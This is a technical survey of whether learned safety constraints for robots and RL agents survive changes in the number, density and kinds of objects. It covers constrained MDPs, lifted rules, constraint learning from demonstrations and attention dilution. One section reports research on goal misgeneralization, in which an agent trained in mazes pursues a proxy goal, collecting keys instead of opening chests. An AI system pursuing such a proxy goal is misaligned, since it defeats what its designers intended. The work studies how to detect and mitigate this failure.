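# Do learned safety constraints survive changes in the number and kind of objects?

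## What an object-level safety constraint is and how a scene can change

A safety constraint is a condition that a machine must satisfy throughout its operation, separate from the reward it receives for doing its task. Many constraints concern objects. For example, a warehouse robot must keep clear of people, and a kitchen robot must not break plates. Engineers can program a constraint by hand or train a system to respect it, usually in scenes with a few familiar objects. The system may later encounter more objects, objects packed closer together, or types that were absent from training. Whether the constraint still holds in these scenes depends on what the system learned in training.

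### Limits on average and limits at every step

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. At each time step t the system observes a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ and receives a numerical reward r. A policy, written π, assigns a probability to each action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where E is the average over the random course of events and γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

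This formula does not stop a policy from causing harm when doing so increases the reward. A constrained Markov decision process therefore adds a second signal, a cost c for unsafe events. The goal is then to find the policy that maximises R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d, where C(π) is the expected total cost and d is a budget. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing the constraint and counts this one among the most popular. The cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so an algorithm can subtract a weighted cost from the reward and maximise the result as usual.

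A limit on average cost can still allow some very unsafe episodes. Experiments on Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks, often allow an average cost of 25 per episode. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and we ignore the discount γ, a robot can meet that limit by behaving perfectly in three episodes out of four and spending 100 steps in the danger zone in the fourth. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that such limits suit battery use or wear and tear, but not collisions. When they raised the limit from 0 to 15, existing algorithms became significantly less safe on the easier tasks and gained little reward.

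For collisions, the natural constraint limits the cost at every step: c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ w for all t. In *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot that may release a glass only when the glass stands on a stable surface. One wrong release breaks the glass, even if the average cost is low. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* that, under such a limit, low cost at one step cannot offset excess cost at another.

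Chance constraints lie between the two because they bound the probability that an episode contains any violation. That probability never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps per episode, so a budget of 0.01 expected unsafe steps guarantees that at most 1% of episodes contain a violation, while a budget of 25 doesn't limit that share.

### A cup, some electronics and a rule with a variable

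Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a robot arm that may carry a dry sponge over a laptop but not a cup of water. Take a variant with a fixed distance:

*For every object x: if x is an electronic device and the arm holds a cup of liquid, then distance(cup, x) ≥ 10 cm.*

This is a lifted constraint. It refers to a variable, x, and so applies to any number of objects. To ground it is to write it out for the objects of one scene. On a desk with a laptop and a phone, the grounded constraint has two parts: distance(cup, laptop) ≥ 10 cm and distance(cup, phone) ≥ 10 cm. On a workbench with 20 devices it has 20 parts, and all of them must hold at once. A single number can express either case:

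h(s) = minᵢ distance(cup, xᵢ) − 10 cm,

where i runs over the devices present, and the state is safe as long as h(s) is not negative. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, use a function of this form for a simulated arm. They take the smallest distance between the arm, together with anything it holds, and the objects that an instruction names, and subtract a threshold.

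Only the lifted version of a constraint carries over by itself when the number of objects changes. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) notes that a grounded model of a world with eight blocks cannot solve problems with nine. The number of grounded instances also grows as a power of the number of objects, with the number of variables in the rule as the exponent. When the number of devices rises from 2 to 20, the cup rule, which has one device variable, goes from 2 instances to 20. A rule about pairs of devices, such as "never pass the cup between two devices joined by a cable", goes from 1 instance to 190. The number of possible states grows even faster. *Lifted Model Checking for Relational MDPs* (Yang, Raskin and De Raedt, 2021) cites 501 states for five stackable blocks and over 58 million for ten.

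A neural network contains no written rule to check for variables. If every training scene held one laptop and one phone, "avoid all devices" and "avoid the laptop and the phone" fit the training data equally well.

### Four steps, and the change that strains each

To obey the cup rule, a system has to recognise each object, which means finding the laptop, classing it as a device and registering that the cup is full. It then has to compute the relation in the rule, the distance from cup to device, and combine the results over all devices, because one violation among twenty is still a violation. Finally, it has to choose an action that keeps the combined result acceptable while the cup is being moved to its destination.

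The robot arm of Brunke and colleagues uses separate components for this work. Vision models divide the camera images into objects and give each one the best-matching label from a fixed list of categories. A language model, GPT-4o, classifies each pairing of an object with a spatial relation, such as "above" or "around", as safe or unsafe for the item in the gripper. The software then fits a smooth shape to each forbidden region. Forty-five times a second, a safety filter replaces the operator's command with the nearest joint motion that satisfies every constraint. Combining the constraints is trivial because each forbidden region adds one inequality and none can mask another. A network trained end to end may merge these steps. Its aggregator, the step that combines learned features, is typically a sum, mean, maximum or attention-weighted average.

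A count shift from 2 devices to 20 makes the combining step harder, because a network that has only ever merged two sets of features must now merge twenty. It also makes recognition failures more likely, because there are more devices to miss. If the vision system misses any given device 2% of the time, independently of the others, it overlooks at least one device in 4% of scenes with two devices and in 33% of scenes with twenty.

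In *Policy Architectures for Compositional Generalization in Control*, Zhou, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained simulated arms to push three cubes or flip three switches, then tested them with up to six. Networks that treat objects as an unordered set did about as well as a hand-coordinated baseline in most tests, and sometimes better. These results on object count are encouraging, but the tests measured task completion and included no safety rule. In the main runs, the simulator also ignored collisions between cubes, so crowding could not lower the score.

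Crowding is a density shift, a change in how many objects lie close to one another. It can happen with or without an increase in the number of objects. Twenty devices along a ten-metre bench leave the cup plenty of room, but two laptops 15 cm apart leave no passage between them, because the cup must stay 10 cm from each. The system may recognise and measure every object correctly and still have difficulty choosing an action. Guarantees for lifted rules, which use variables in place of specific objects, also tend not to hold in crowded scenes. *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) proves that certain lifted rules extend to any number of objects, but one main condition is that the parts of the goal can be achieved independently and in any order. Objects that block one another can break that condition.

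In a composition shift, familiar objects appear in combinations that were absent from training. For example, a phone might lie on top of a laptop when training showed each of them flat on the table. A network that had learned to measure distance at table height would misplace the raised phone, and this error in the relation step would carry over to the combining step. Zhou and colleagues tested a task version of this shift. They trained one policy on pushing cubes and on stacking them, then tested it on pushing one cube into place and stacking another on top. Networks that model relations between objects succeeded more than 60% of the time, compared with 5% for a plain network.

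A kind shift introduces types of object that were absent from training, such as a hearing aid or an induction hob. The main difficulty is recognising them. The arm may measure the distance to the hearing aid to the millimetre and still carry the cup over it, because no step has classified the hearing aid as a device. A fixed list of categories makes this worse, because an object outside the list still gets the label of the category it most resembles.

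Moving a robot to a new real-world setting combines all of these changes. When an arm moves from an office desk to a repair shop, there are more devices around it, and they are closer together, oddly arranged and of unknown types. A test that changes everything at once cannot show which step failed.

### Three ways for transfer to go wrong

A judgement failure occurs when the system is wrong about whether a state or action violates the constraint. For example, the arm carries the cup 4 cm past the hearing aid while the system's safety estimate stays well above zero. False alarms are also judgement failures, as when the system mistakes a ceramic tile for a tablet.

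In an enforcement failure, the judgement is right, but the system doesn't find or take an action that satisfies the constraint. For example, the cup may be 11 cm from a monitor and moving towards it faster than the arm can brake. The rule still holds, but a violation is already certain. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) separates states that satisfy all constraints now from those in which the policy will keep satisfying them. Zuo and colleagues define the safe actions by working backwards from the final step. An action is safe only if its cost is within the limit and a safe action is still available in every state it can lead to. Each extra device nearby rules out some escape routes, so the set of safe actions shrinks quickly as the scene gets denser.

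Loss of progress means the system satisfies the constraint only by failing to complete its task. For example, the arm stops at the edge of the crowded bench and never delivers the cup. Stopping is correct if no safe route exists, so a fair test has to establish that there was a safe route.

The boundaries between these kinds of failure are not always clear. A false alarm is a judgement failure, but an observer sees an arm that does not move. Many learned safety estimates also depend on a prediction of what the arm can still do, so a wrong value may come from a misread distance or from a wrong prediction.

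The collision rate, which is the figure usually reported, combines all this into one number. Tabbara and colleagues tested a simulated arm that had to place a block in a goal region while avoiding one or two named objects, using the same 50 scenes for each condition. Without a filter, the arm always completed the task but collided in 76% of episodes. With a learned filter, it collided in 46%, whether the filter received exact object positions or worked from camera images. But the arm completed its task in 60% of episodes with exact positions and only 40% with cameras, and the camera version overrode the arm's commands about twice as often (18% of time steps against 9%). Fifty scenes is a small sample, but a gap of ten completed tasks is large enough to take seriously. It suggests poorer recognition but does not prove it, because the camera version also averages its image features into one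 vector and may lose spatial detail.

Ranking systems by violations alone can favour the wrong one. In one Safety Gymnasium task, a small robot must reach goals among hazards. Wagner and colleagues found that an established algorithm called constrained policy optimisation finished 86% of episodes without a violation, compared with 68% for their own method. But the robot using the established algorithm mostly made little progress towards the goals. When they computed a "safe reward", which counts every episode with a violation as zero, the established algorithm scored −1.3 and their method scored 1.6.

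To tell the failures apart, testers need to know at least the completion rate, how often a filter intervened, whether the system's own estimate had flagged the action that caused the failure, and whether a safe alternative existed. They can also test judgement without running a robot. Tabbara and colleagues asked eleven vision-language models to classify 250 images of violations and 250 without. The best model overall caught 56% of the violations and cleared 95% of the harmless scenes, while two others classed every image as harmless. A filter built on either of those two would never intervene, so the arm would finish its tasks as quickly as it would without a filter.

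### What "learned" refers to

Reports that a learned constraint carried over to a new scene can mean different things, because the system may have learned the rule itself, how to recognise objects, or only how to behave under a rule that somebody wrote down. Zhao and colleagues sort existing methods partly by whether the algorithm knows the cost function in advance or has to learn it. Four of the systems discussed here differ as follows.

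| Work | Source of the rule | Recognition | Choice of safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Learned from demonstrations | Not at issue (simulated control tasks) | Learned policy |
| Brunke and colleagues | Pretrained language model | Pretrained vision models | Hand-built filter |
| Tabbara and colleagues | Hand-written distance function | Exact positions, or a pretrained vision-language model | Learned filter |
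| Wagner and colleagues | Cost signal from the simulator | Simulated lidar (distance sensors) in the navigation tasks | Learned policy |

The strongest of these results comes from the arm with the hand-built filter. With a cup of water in a scene of books and a laptop, the arm violated some constraint in 59% of time steps without a filter, in 42% with a filter for collisions only, and in none with the full system. The zero applies only to constraints that the language model had produced. In a separate check against more than 50 constraints with known answers, the model found 99% of the correct ones, but only 60% of its proposals were correct. The incorrect constraints restrict the arm unnecessarily and hinder its progress. Brunke and colleagues also ran the arm in a cluttered scene with 17 objects. A larger scene tests this design's vision and language models and its filter's ability to satisfy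 many inequalities at once. The design has no trained combining step, so the result is not evidence of whether a trained one would cope with a larger scene.

The most ambitious case is learning the rule itself. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) infer constraints from demonstrations by a safe expert whose goals are known. Their algorithm looks for high-reward behaviour that the expert could have chosen but didn't, and infers that a constraint forbids it. With a single task, this tends to forbid everything the expert happened not to do, so they pool demonstrations from several tasks in one environment. Even then, the data cannot distinguish between constraints that differ only in states the expert never visited. For example, if an expert steers a cup around one laptop and one phone, the demonstrations don't show whether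 the rule also covers a hearing aid, and more demonstrations at the same desk would not settle it.

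## Learning rules over variables instead of particular objects

If a system stores a separate decision for every complete scene, adding one object creates a scene it has no entry for. Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens (2001) addressed this problem in *Relational Reinforcement Learning*, a founding paper of the field of that name. They described a state as a set of facts about objects, such as on(a, b) for "block a is on block b" and clear(a) for "nothing is on block a". Their system learned rules with variables in place of a and b.

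### Why the number of objects drops out

One rule is enough to take apart every stack of blocks: *if X is clear and X is on another block Y, move X to the table.* To apply it, a program searches the current facts for blocks that can stand in for X and Y. With 30 blocks, the program has more candidates to check than with 3, but the rule stays the same.

Džeroski and colleagues built on Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. They replaced the usual table of estimates with a decision tree whose tests contain variables, such as "is anything on top of X?". The estimates still depended on the number of blocks, because a taller stack takes more moves to clear, which delays the reward. So they also trained trees that only classify actions as optimal or non-optimal, which carry over more easily to larger worlds. A safety constraint is a classification of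 this kind, since whether a cup is too close to a laptop doesn't depend on how many other laptops there are.

### Safe Action Model learning, step by step

A system that learns by trial and error discovers that an action is harmful by taking it. Juba and colleagues avoid this by learning only from recordings of earlier runs. Their algorithm, Safe Action Model (SAM) learning, lists each action's preconditions (the facts that must hold before the action) and effects (the facts that it changes). An ordinary planning program then uses these lists to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal.

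An engineer can express some safety rules as preconditions. Take an action Place(c, t), which puts cup c on surface t, and suppose that the surface must not be electronic. The algorithm has to discover this condition from recordings, and it proceeds as follows:

1. List every fact that can be stated about the action's parameters, together with its negation. Treat all of them as preconditions, and assume that the action has no effects.
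2. For each recorded transition, delete every precondition that was false just before the action. The action went ahead without it, so it can't be necessary.
3. Add as an effect every fact that was false before the action and true after it.

Suppose the available facts are holding(c), full(c), electronic(t) and on(c, t). Two recorded transitions, one with a full mug and one with an empty glass, change the lists like this:

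| Transition | Remaining preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | All four facts and their four negations | None |
| Place(mug, table), mug full | holding(c), full(c), not electronic(t), not on(c, t) | on(c, t), not holding(c) |
| Place(glass, shelf), glass empty | holding(c), not electronic(t), not on(c, t) | on(c, t), not holding(c) |

At the start, the preconditions contradict one another, so the planner can't use the action. The recording with the mug rules out half of them, and the one with the glass then shows that the cup need not be full. The learned rule applies to any cup and any surface, however many there are. It forbids placing a cup on a laptop because no recording has refuted the precondition "not electronic(t)", even though none shows a spill.

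### What the guarantee covers

Juba and colleagues call a learned model safe if, whenever it permits an action in any state, the true model also permits that action and predicts the same next state. Any plan that works in a safe model therefore works in reality.

The proof starts from the initial list of preconditions, which contains every true one. The algorithm deletes a fact only if it was false when the action was carried out. True preconditions are never false then, so they all stay on the list. The learned list of effects can omit a true effect only if that fact already held before the action in every recording. The fact then remains among the learned preconditions, so it holds whenever the model permits the action, and the predicted state is still correct.

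Caution has a price, because the model may forbid actions that are harmless. Juba and colleagues bound how many recorded runs, m, are enough to make this rare:

m ≥ (1/ε) · (2N ln 3 + ln(1/δ)).

Here N is the number of ways to fill the slots of each kind of fact with the parameters of each action. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model then fails on at most a fraction ε of new problems. For each of the N combinations, the preconditions may contain the fact, its negation or neither, and so may the effects. There are therefore 3²ᴺ possible models, and the term 2N ln 3 is the logarithm of that number. A model that fails on more than a fraction ε of problems agrees with m random runs with probability at most e^(−εm). When m meets the bound, these probabilities sum to less than δ over all such models.

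In their example of a truck that delivers packages, N is 6, and 324 runs are enough for ε = δ = 5%. The formula does not include the number of trucks, packages or places. In practice the algorithm needed far fewer runs. It recovered the true model from at most two runs on twelve standard planning domains, and in blocks world one run was enough for every size from seven to fourteen blocks.

The safety result holds in every state that the facts describe correctly, so changing the number of objects doesn't weaken it. The bound on m, however, assumes that new problems come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. In a larger or unusually arranged scene, the planner may find no permitted plan, in which case it fails to make progress but doesn't violate a constraint.

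### What lies outside it

The guarantee assumes that actions have deterministic effects, that the system observes every fact correctly, and that each parameter of an action stands for a different object. It also assumes that the preconditions are a list of facts that must all hold. The original cup rule breaks this last assumption. It forbids only liquid near electronics, so its precondition is "the cup is not full *or* the surface is not electronic", and only one of those facts has to hold.

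Suppose a third recording shows someone putting an empty glass on a laptop, which is harmless. The algorithm then deletes "not electronic(t)". It has already deleted "full(c)" and "not full(c)", so the model now permits a full cup on a laptop. The remedy Juba and colleagues describe is to start from all "or" combinations of up to k facts instead of single facts. The combination in the cup rule was true in all three recordings, so it would survive. But the algorithm would have many more candidates to rule out, so it would need more recordings.

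Preconditions are also limited to the action's own parameters. For example, a rule that no device may be within 10 cm of the cup involves devices that aren't parameters of Place(c, t). To express this rule, an engineer would have to supply a predicate such as device_near(t), and other software would have to compute it by checking all the devices in the room.

A missing predicate is a more serious problem. If the state description has no electronic(t), the initial list doesn't contain the true precondition, so the proof fails at its first step. The same two recordings would then produce a model that permits a full cup on a laptop, and more recordings would not correct it.

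An unseen type of object causes a similar problem. If an induction hob belongs to no known type, the planner has no action that applies to it. If the vision software labels the hob as an ordinary surface, electronic(hob) is false in the description, and the model permits placing the cup on it.

### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

Many robots work with distances, speeds and forces, so there is no short list of facts to start from. Inverse constraint learning instead looks for a forbidden region that explains an expert's behaviour. Kim and colleagues treat this as a game between two players. One trains a policy to maximize reward under a candidate constraint. The other then picks the constraint that the policies trained so far violate most relative to the expert. After enough rounds, one candidate constraint yields a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and violates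 the true constraint hardly more than the expert does.

Researchers tested whether learning from several tasks helps, using a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through walls but was penalized for doing so. From demonstrations of one task, the algorithm inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and merging them also failed. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze.

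This constraint would not work in a different maze, because it is a function of the robot's position. It is in effect a map of particular walls, which makes it a grounded constraint. Kim and colleagues prove that a constraint learned from enough tasks, drawn at random from a fixed distribution, works on average for further tasks from that distribution, but they too assume that the environment stays the same.

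Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, chose inputs that are not tied to a place. Their robot measures its speed and acceleration, and how close the hazards are in each of 16 directions. The algorithm draws boxes around the values that occur in the demonstrations and forbids everything outside them, which gives a readable logical formula. In the Goal task, the robot drives to a target while avoiding hazards. In the Push task, it has to push a box there. The true safety rule is the same in both tasks, so a correctly learned constraint should carry over. The table shows the results for a simple robot called Point, with reward first and cost second:

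| Constraint learned from | Used in Goal | Used in Push |
|---|---|---|
| Goal demonstrations | 13.9 / 27.9 | 0.6 / 54.5 |
| Push demonstrations | 0.5 / 4.5 | 0.6 / 26.2 |

The constraint learned from Goal was too lenient for Push, where it roughly doubled the cost. The constraint learned from Push was too strict for Goal, where the robot was very safe but earned almost no reward. Each formula reflected some of the expert's behavior in its original task. The one from Goal, for example, limits speed and acceleration as well as distances to hazards. Poor demonstrations in Push may also have contributed, since current algorithms do badly in that task even when they have the true constraint.

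Changing the robot did less harm than changing the task, but it affected the two robots differently. With a constraint learned from a car-like robot, the Point robot got a reward of 12.2 in the Goal task, but its cost rose from 27.9 to 41.0. When the car-like robot used Point's constraint, its cost stayed about the same, while its reward fell from 15.1 to 4.9.

### Removing the task from the constraint

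One way to keep habits from the task out of the constraint is to separate the two explicitly. In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, Jang, Song and Park (2023) first infer a total reward that explains the expert's behaviour. They then split it into a task reward and a remainder, which becomes the constraint. The task reward may use only features the engineer has marked as relevant to the task, such as the distance to the goal, and must explain as much of the behaviour as it can. For a new task, the engineer supplies a new task reward and trains a new policy under the old constraint.

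The main test was a simulated tray that had to carry an object without tilting it by more than 15°. The algorithm learned from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object. With new objects, it succeeded in up to 89.1% of trials and beat the next best method by up to 72%. The competing methods did much better when the object and the start and goal positions resembled those in the demonstrations, which suggests that the constraints they learned still contained parts of the original task.

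Jang and colleagues also transferred a constraint from a bar-shaped to a T-shaped object on a real robot arm. The constraint carried over, but the policy did not, so the robot had to practise with real objects for about two hours. A motorised mechanism put the object back whenever it fell. Such falls are acceptable for a block on a tray, but not for a constraint that must hold from the first attempt. The experiment also did not test recognition, because the system received the object's tilt directly, and tilt means the same thing for both shapes.

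Some constraints depend on the order of events. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns formulas such as "stay away from blue regions until you have reached a green one". A genetic algorithm mutates and recombines candidate formulas to find one that every demonstration satisfies and that the policies trained so far violate. The system then trains a new policy under that formula and repeats the search.

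In one task, a gripper had to insert a peg into a shallow hole while keeping the peg in contact with the hole. The demonstrations used holes tilted by at most 10° either way, and the tests used tilts of 45° and 90°. The resulting policies violated the true constraint in 63.3% of simulated trials. A trial counted as a violation if contact was lost for even a single time step, and the violations were generally slight.

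Cho and colleagues took one of the learned formulas for this task and looked only at trials that satisfied it. Of those trials, 11.2% violated the true constraint, so the formula was close to correct. Much of the 63.3% therefore probably came from policies that did not obey the formula, which would be mainly a failure of enforcement rather than judgement. However, this is only one formula, and other runs may have produced worse ones.

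The formula could carry over to steep holes partly because Cho and colleagues measured the gripper and peg positions relative to the hole. Their navigation tests varied the number of coloured regions, but the system received only the distance and direction of the nearest region of each colour. In both cases, the choice of inputs removed much of the change before learning began. The constraint did not have to combine information from a growing number of regions, so these tests don't show whether it could.

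### Learning to plan under a stated constraint

A language model can also receive the constraint as text along with the problem. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write plans in four domains. In Blocksworld, a typical constraint requires block b1 to be on the table at some point before block b2 is. This constraint is grounded, meaning that it names particular blocks, and a new problem may have a different one. The model therefore has to learn to obey whatever constraints the problem's author states.

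Training had two stages. The model first imitated plans that a checking program had verified. It then wrote its own plans and received a reward based on the checker's verdict, with a heavier penalty for breaking a safety constraint than for missing the goal. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, the results on 50 unseen Blocksworld problems were:

| Stage | Successful plans | Precondition errors | Safety violations |
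|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| After imitation | 66% | 20% | 10% |
| After reinforcement learning | 82% | 8% | 4% |

The untrained model has the lowest violation rate in the last column because the checker stops at a plan's first error. In 49 of that model's 50 plans, the first error was a precondition error, meaning an impossible action such as lifting a block from under another, so the checker never reached any later safety violations. The one remaining plan violated a safety constraint. Among plans without precondition errors, five of 40 violated a constraint after imitation and two of 46 after reinforcement learning. The improvement between the two training stages was only three fewer violations in this sample.

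Results from another untrained model, Qwen3-14B, support this reading. In the Grippers domain, where a robot carries objects between rooms, it made no formatting errors, and only 46% of its plans contained impossible actions. More of its plans therefore ran far enough to break a safety constraint, and another 46% of its plans did.

Fan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B and Llama-8B on all four domains together:

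| Domain | Qwen3-14B: violations after imitation → after reinforcement learning | Llama-8B: violations after imitation → after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 2% → 0% | 2% → 2% |
| Ferry | 10% → 0% | 16% → 4% |
| Grippers | 4% → 2% | 8% → 2% |
| Spanner | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

After both stages, Qwen3-14B solved 88–100% of the problems, depending on the domain, and Llama-8B solved 78–94%. The test domains were the same four that the models trained on, although Fan and colleagues call the result cross-domain generalisation. Training and test problems also both had three to six blocks. The results show that the models can solve new problems of a familiar kind, but they provide little evidence about problems with seven blocks and none about new domains.

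Fan and colleagues translated the Blocksworld problems from the formal planning language into English without changing the objects or constraints. This raised the trained Qwen3-14B's violation rate from 0% to 8%.

### When two rules fit the same scenes

A rule with variables can still be the wrong rule. The clearest demonstration involves a goal rather than a constraint. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and earned a reward, while keys earned nothing by themselves. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

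In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. It sometimes tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying. In training, keys had been scarce and chests plentiful, so an agent that collected every key also opened nearly as many chests as possible. The reward therefore did little to distinguish the goal of collecting keys from the goal of opening chests.

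Langosco and colleagues compare this to a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. Two rewards can fit every observed situation and still differ in others, as can two constraints inferred from demonstrations.

The ratio of objects can hide a constraint in the same way. Suppose a robot may carry a tray of cups only when every cup has a lid, and every training scene has exactly as many lids as cups. Two rules then fit all the data:

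- *For every cup x: x has a lid.*
- *For every lid y: y is on a cup.*

Both are lifted constraints, but with ten cups and six lids, the second rule allows the robot to set off with four open cups. Changing the number of objects would not reveal this error if there were always as many lids as cups, so a useful test needs scenes in which the two rules give different results.

If the state description included both conditions as ready-made facts, SAM learning would cautiously keep both, because no recording would contradict either. The robot would never set off with an open cup, but it would also not move when there was a spare lid. A neural network trained on the same scenes does not keep both conditions by default and may learn either rule.

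### Training on the scenes where the rules disagree

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose a remedy for policies that learn the wrong goal. Ordinary training maximises the average reward over randomly generated scenes. If the true goal and a substitute call for different actions in only a few scenes, a policy that pursues the substitute loses very little reward on average. They prove that when the share of such scenes is no larger than the error tolerated in training, a policy can count as nearly optimal in training and still pursue the wrong goal in use.

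Their alternative uses regret, the gap between the reward a policy earns in a scene and the highest reward any policy could earn there. An adversary selects the scenes with the largest regret, and the policy trains on those. A policy that collects useless keys has high regret in mazes with many keys, so the adversary keeps choosing such mazes until the policy improves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average reward in use is within ε of the best possible, for any mixture of scenes the adversary can choose from.

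The experiments came close to this ideal only under favourable conditions. In their version of Keys and Chests, most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. With random sampling, the agent pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the training mazes were of the test type. The most flexible adversary, which could also edit mazes, prevented this even when only one maze in 100,000 was of the test type. But it was given the exact highest reward for each maze, which is rarely available in practice.

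When the same adversary had to estimate regret from the best score so far, it did worse than random sampling. The agent rarely scores high by chance in mazes with few chests, so the estimate of the best possible score stayed too low. This made the regret look small, and the adversary skipped the mazes the agent needed.

Applying this method to constraints would take two further steps. First, violations would have to lower the policy's score, because breaking a rule often increases the reward, and a policy that does so may otherwise show no regret. Second, the training environment would have to generate the scenes that test the constraint, such as a tray with more cups than lids, and score them correctly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward signal in such scenes, but note that in practice the reward may be wrong in these rare cases.

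## How neural networks combine many objects, and how the result changes with their number

Better training scenes can help a network learn the right rule, but the network must also be able to represent that rule and compute it for more objects than it trained on. A symbolic program checks a rule such as "no object on the bench is hazardous" one object at a time, whereas a neural network merges what it has computed about all the objects into a few numbers. The result can change with the number of objects even when nothing relevant to the rule has changed.

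### Message passing and four ways to merge

A graph neural network (GNN) treats objects as nodes and the relations between them as edges. Each node v has a list of numbers, h_v, that describes its object. In each round of message passing, every node collects messages from its neighbours and updates its own list:

h_v ← U( h_v, AGG { M(h_v, h_u, e_uv) : u is a neighbour of v } ).

M is a small network that computes a message from the two nodes and the edge e_uv between them. AGG is the aggregator, and U is another small network that computes the new list. After a few rounds, a final aggregator merges all the nodes, and a last network turns the result into an output, such as a safety estimate. Every node uses the same M and U, so the trained weights can be applied to a graph of any size.

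That does not make the output correct at every size. Take a scene of n objects, exactly one of them hazardous, and suppose the network has computed a signal of 1 for the hazard and 0 for everything else. The merged signal depends on the aggregator:

| Aggregator | 16 objects | 1,024 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 |
| Softmax attention | 0.91 | 0.13 |

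Softmax attention is a weighted average. The network gives each object i a score sᵢ, and the object's weight is exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(sⱼ) over all objects j. If the hazard scores 5 points more than each of the n − 1 harmless objects, as assumed in the table, its weight is e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1), where e⁵ is about 148.

The mean dilutes a hazard fastest as the number of objects grows. A network trained on scenes of 16 objects might learn to raise an alarm when the mean is above 0.03, halfway between 0 (no hazard) and 0.06 (one hazard). It would then miss a single hazard in any scene of 34 or more objects.

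The sum does well in the table only because harmless objects contribute exactly zero. If each contributed 0.01, 16 harmless objects would add up to 0.16, and 1,024 would add up to 10.24, about ten times the signal of a real hazard. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, every scene with more than 50 harmless objects would cause a false alarm.

The maximum avoids both problems and suits rules about the worst object. However, a single false reading is enough to trigger such a rule, and the maximum discards counts. A network that merges objects only by maximum gets the same result from two identical cups as from three, so it can't enforce "at most two cups on the tray".

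### Why softmax attention spreads out

The attention weight in the table falls because the hazard's score advantage stays the same while the number of competitors grows. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that this happens whenever the scores stay within fixed bounds. Suppose every score lies between a and b. The numerator of any weight is at most eᵇ, and the denominator is a sum of n terms that are each at least eᵃ. Exchanging a and b gives the smallest possible weight, so

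e^−(b−a) / n ≤ weight ≤ e^(b−a) / n.

Every weight, including that of the most important item, is therefore of order 1/n. Many networks divide the scores by a number called the temperature before they compute the weights. A low temperature widens the gap between a and b, which delays the decline, but at any fixed temperature above zero the weights still fall to order 1/n as n grows.

Veličković and colleagues also prove that the scores in a Transformer, the standard architecture of language models, stay within fixed bounds if the inputs come from a finite vocabulary. The proof uses the vocabulary only to keep the inputs in a bounded region, so it also applies to sensor readings with a limited range. When they gave two small language models, Gemma 2B and 7B, a file of about 4,000 tokens (pieces of text), the gap between the highest and lowest score averaged just under 6, so a score advantage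 of 5 is realistic. An item that scores 5 higher than every other item keeps more than half of the total weight in sets of up to 149 items.

For the cup rule, suppose that one device is 5 cm from the cup, all the others are 100 cm away, and attention takes a weighted average of the distances, giving the near device about 150 times the weight of each other device. With 16 devices the average is 14 cm, which later layers could learn to correct. With 1,024 it is 88 cm, and the cup appears safe. A network that attends to image patches or lidar points can easily have that many items, even though a desk would not hold that many devices.

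Veličković and colleagues tested the effect on a simple task. A network with a single attention step had to find the item with the highest priority in a set and report its class. It trained on sets of at most 16 items. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over ten training runs:

| Items in the set | 16 | 32 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
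| Standard softmax | 98.6 | 97.1 | 94.3 | 81.3 | 53.8 | 22.6 | 12.4 |
| Adaptive temperature | 98.6 | 97.1 | 94.5 | 82.1 | 57.7 | 24.9 | 14.0 |

The error rate roughly doubles from 16 to 32 items (1.4% to 2.9%) and again from 32 to 64 (5.7%), long before the collapse at large sizes. These increases hardly matter for a task score, but they are serious for a constraint that must hold at every step.

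### Sharper attention and its limits

The second row of the table shows a remedy that Veličković and colleagues propose and describe as ad hoc. It lowers the temperature when the weights are spread widely and doesn't require retraining the network, but the gains are small.

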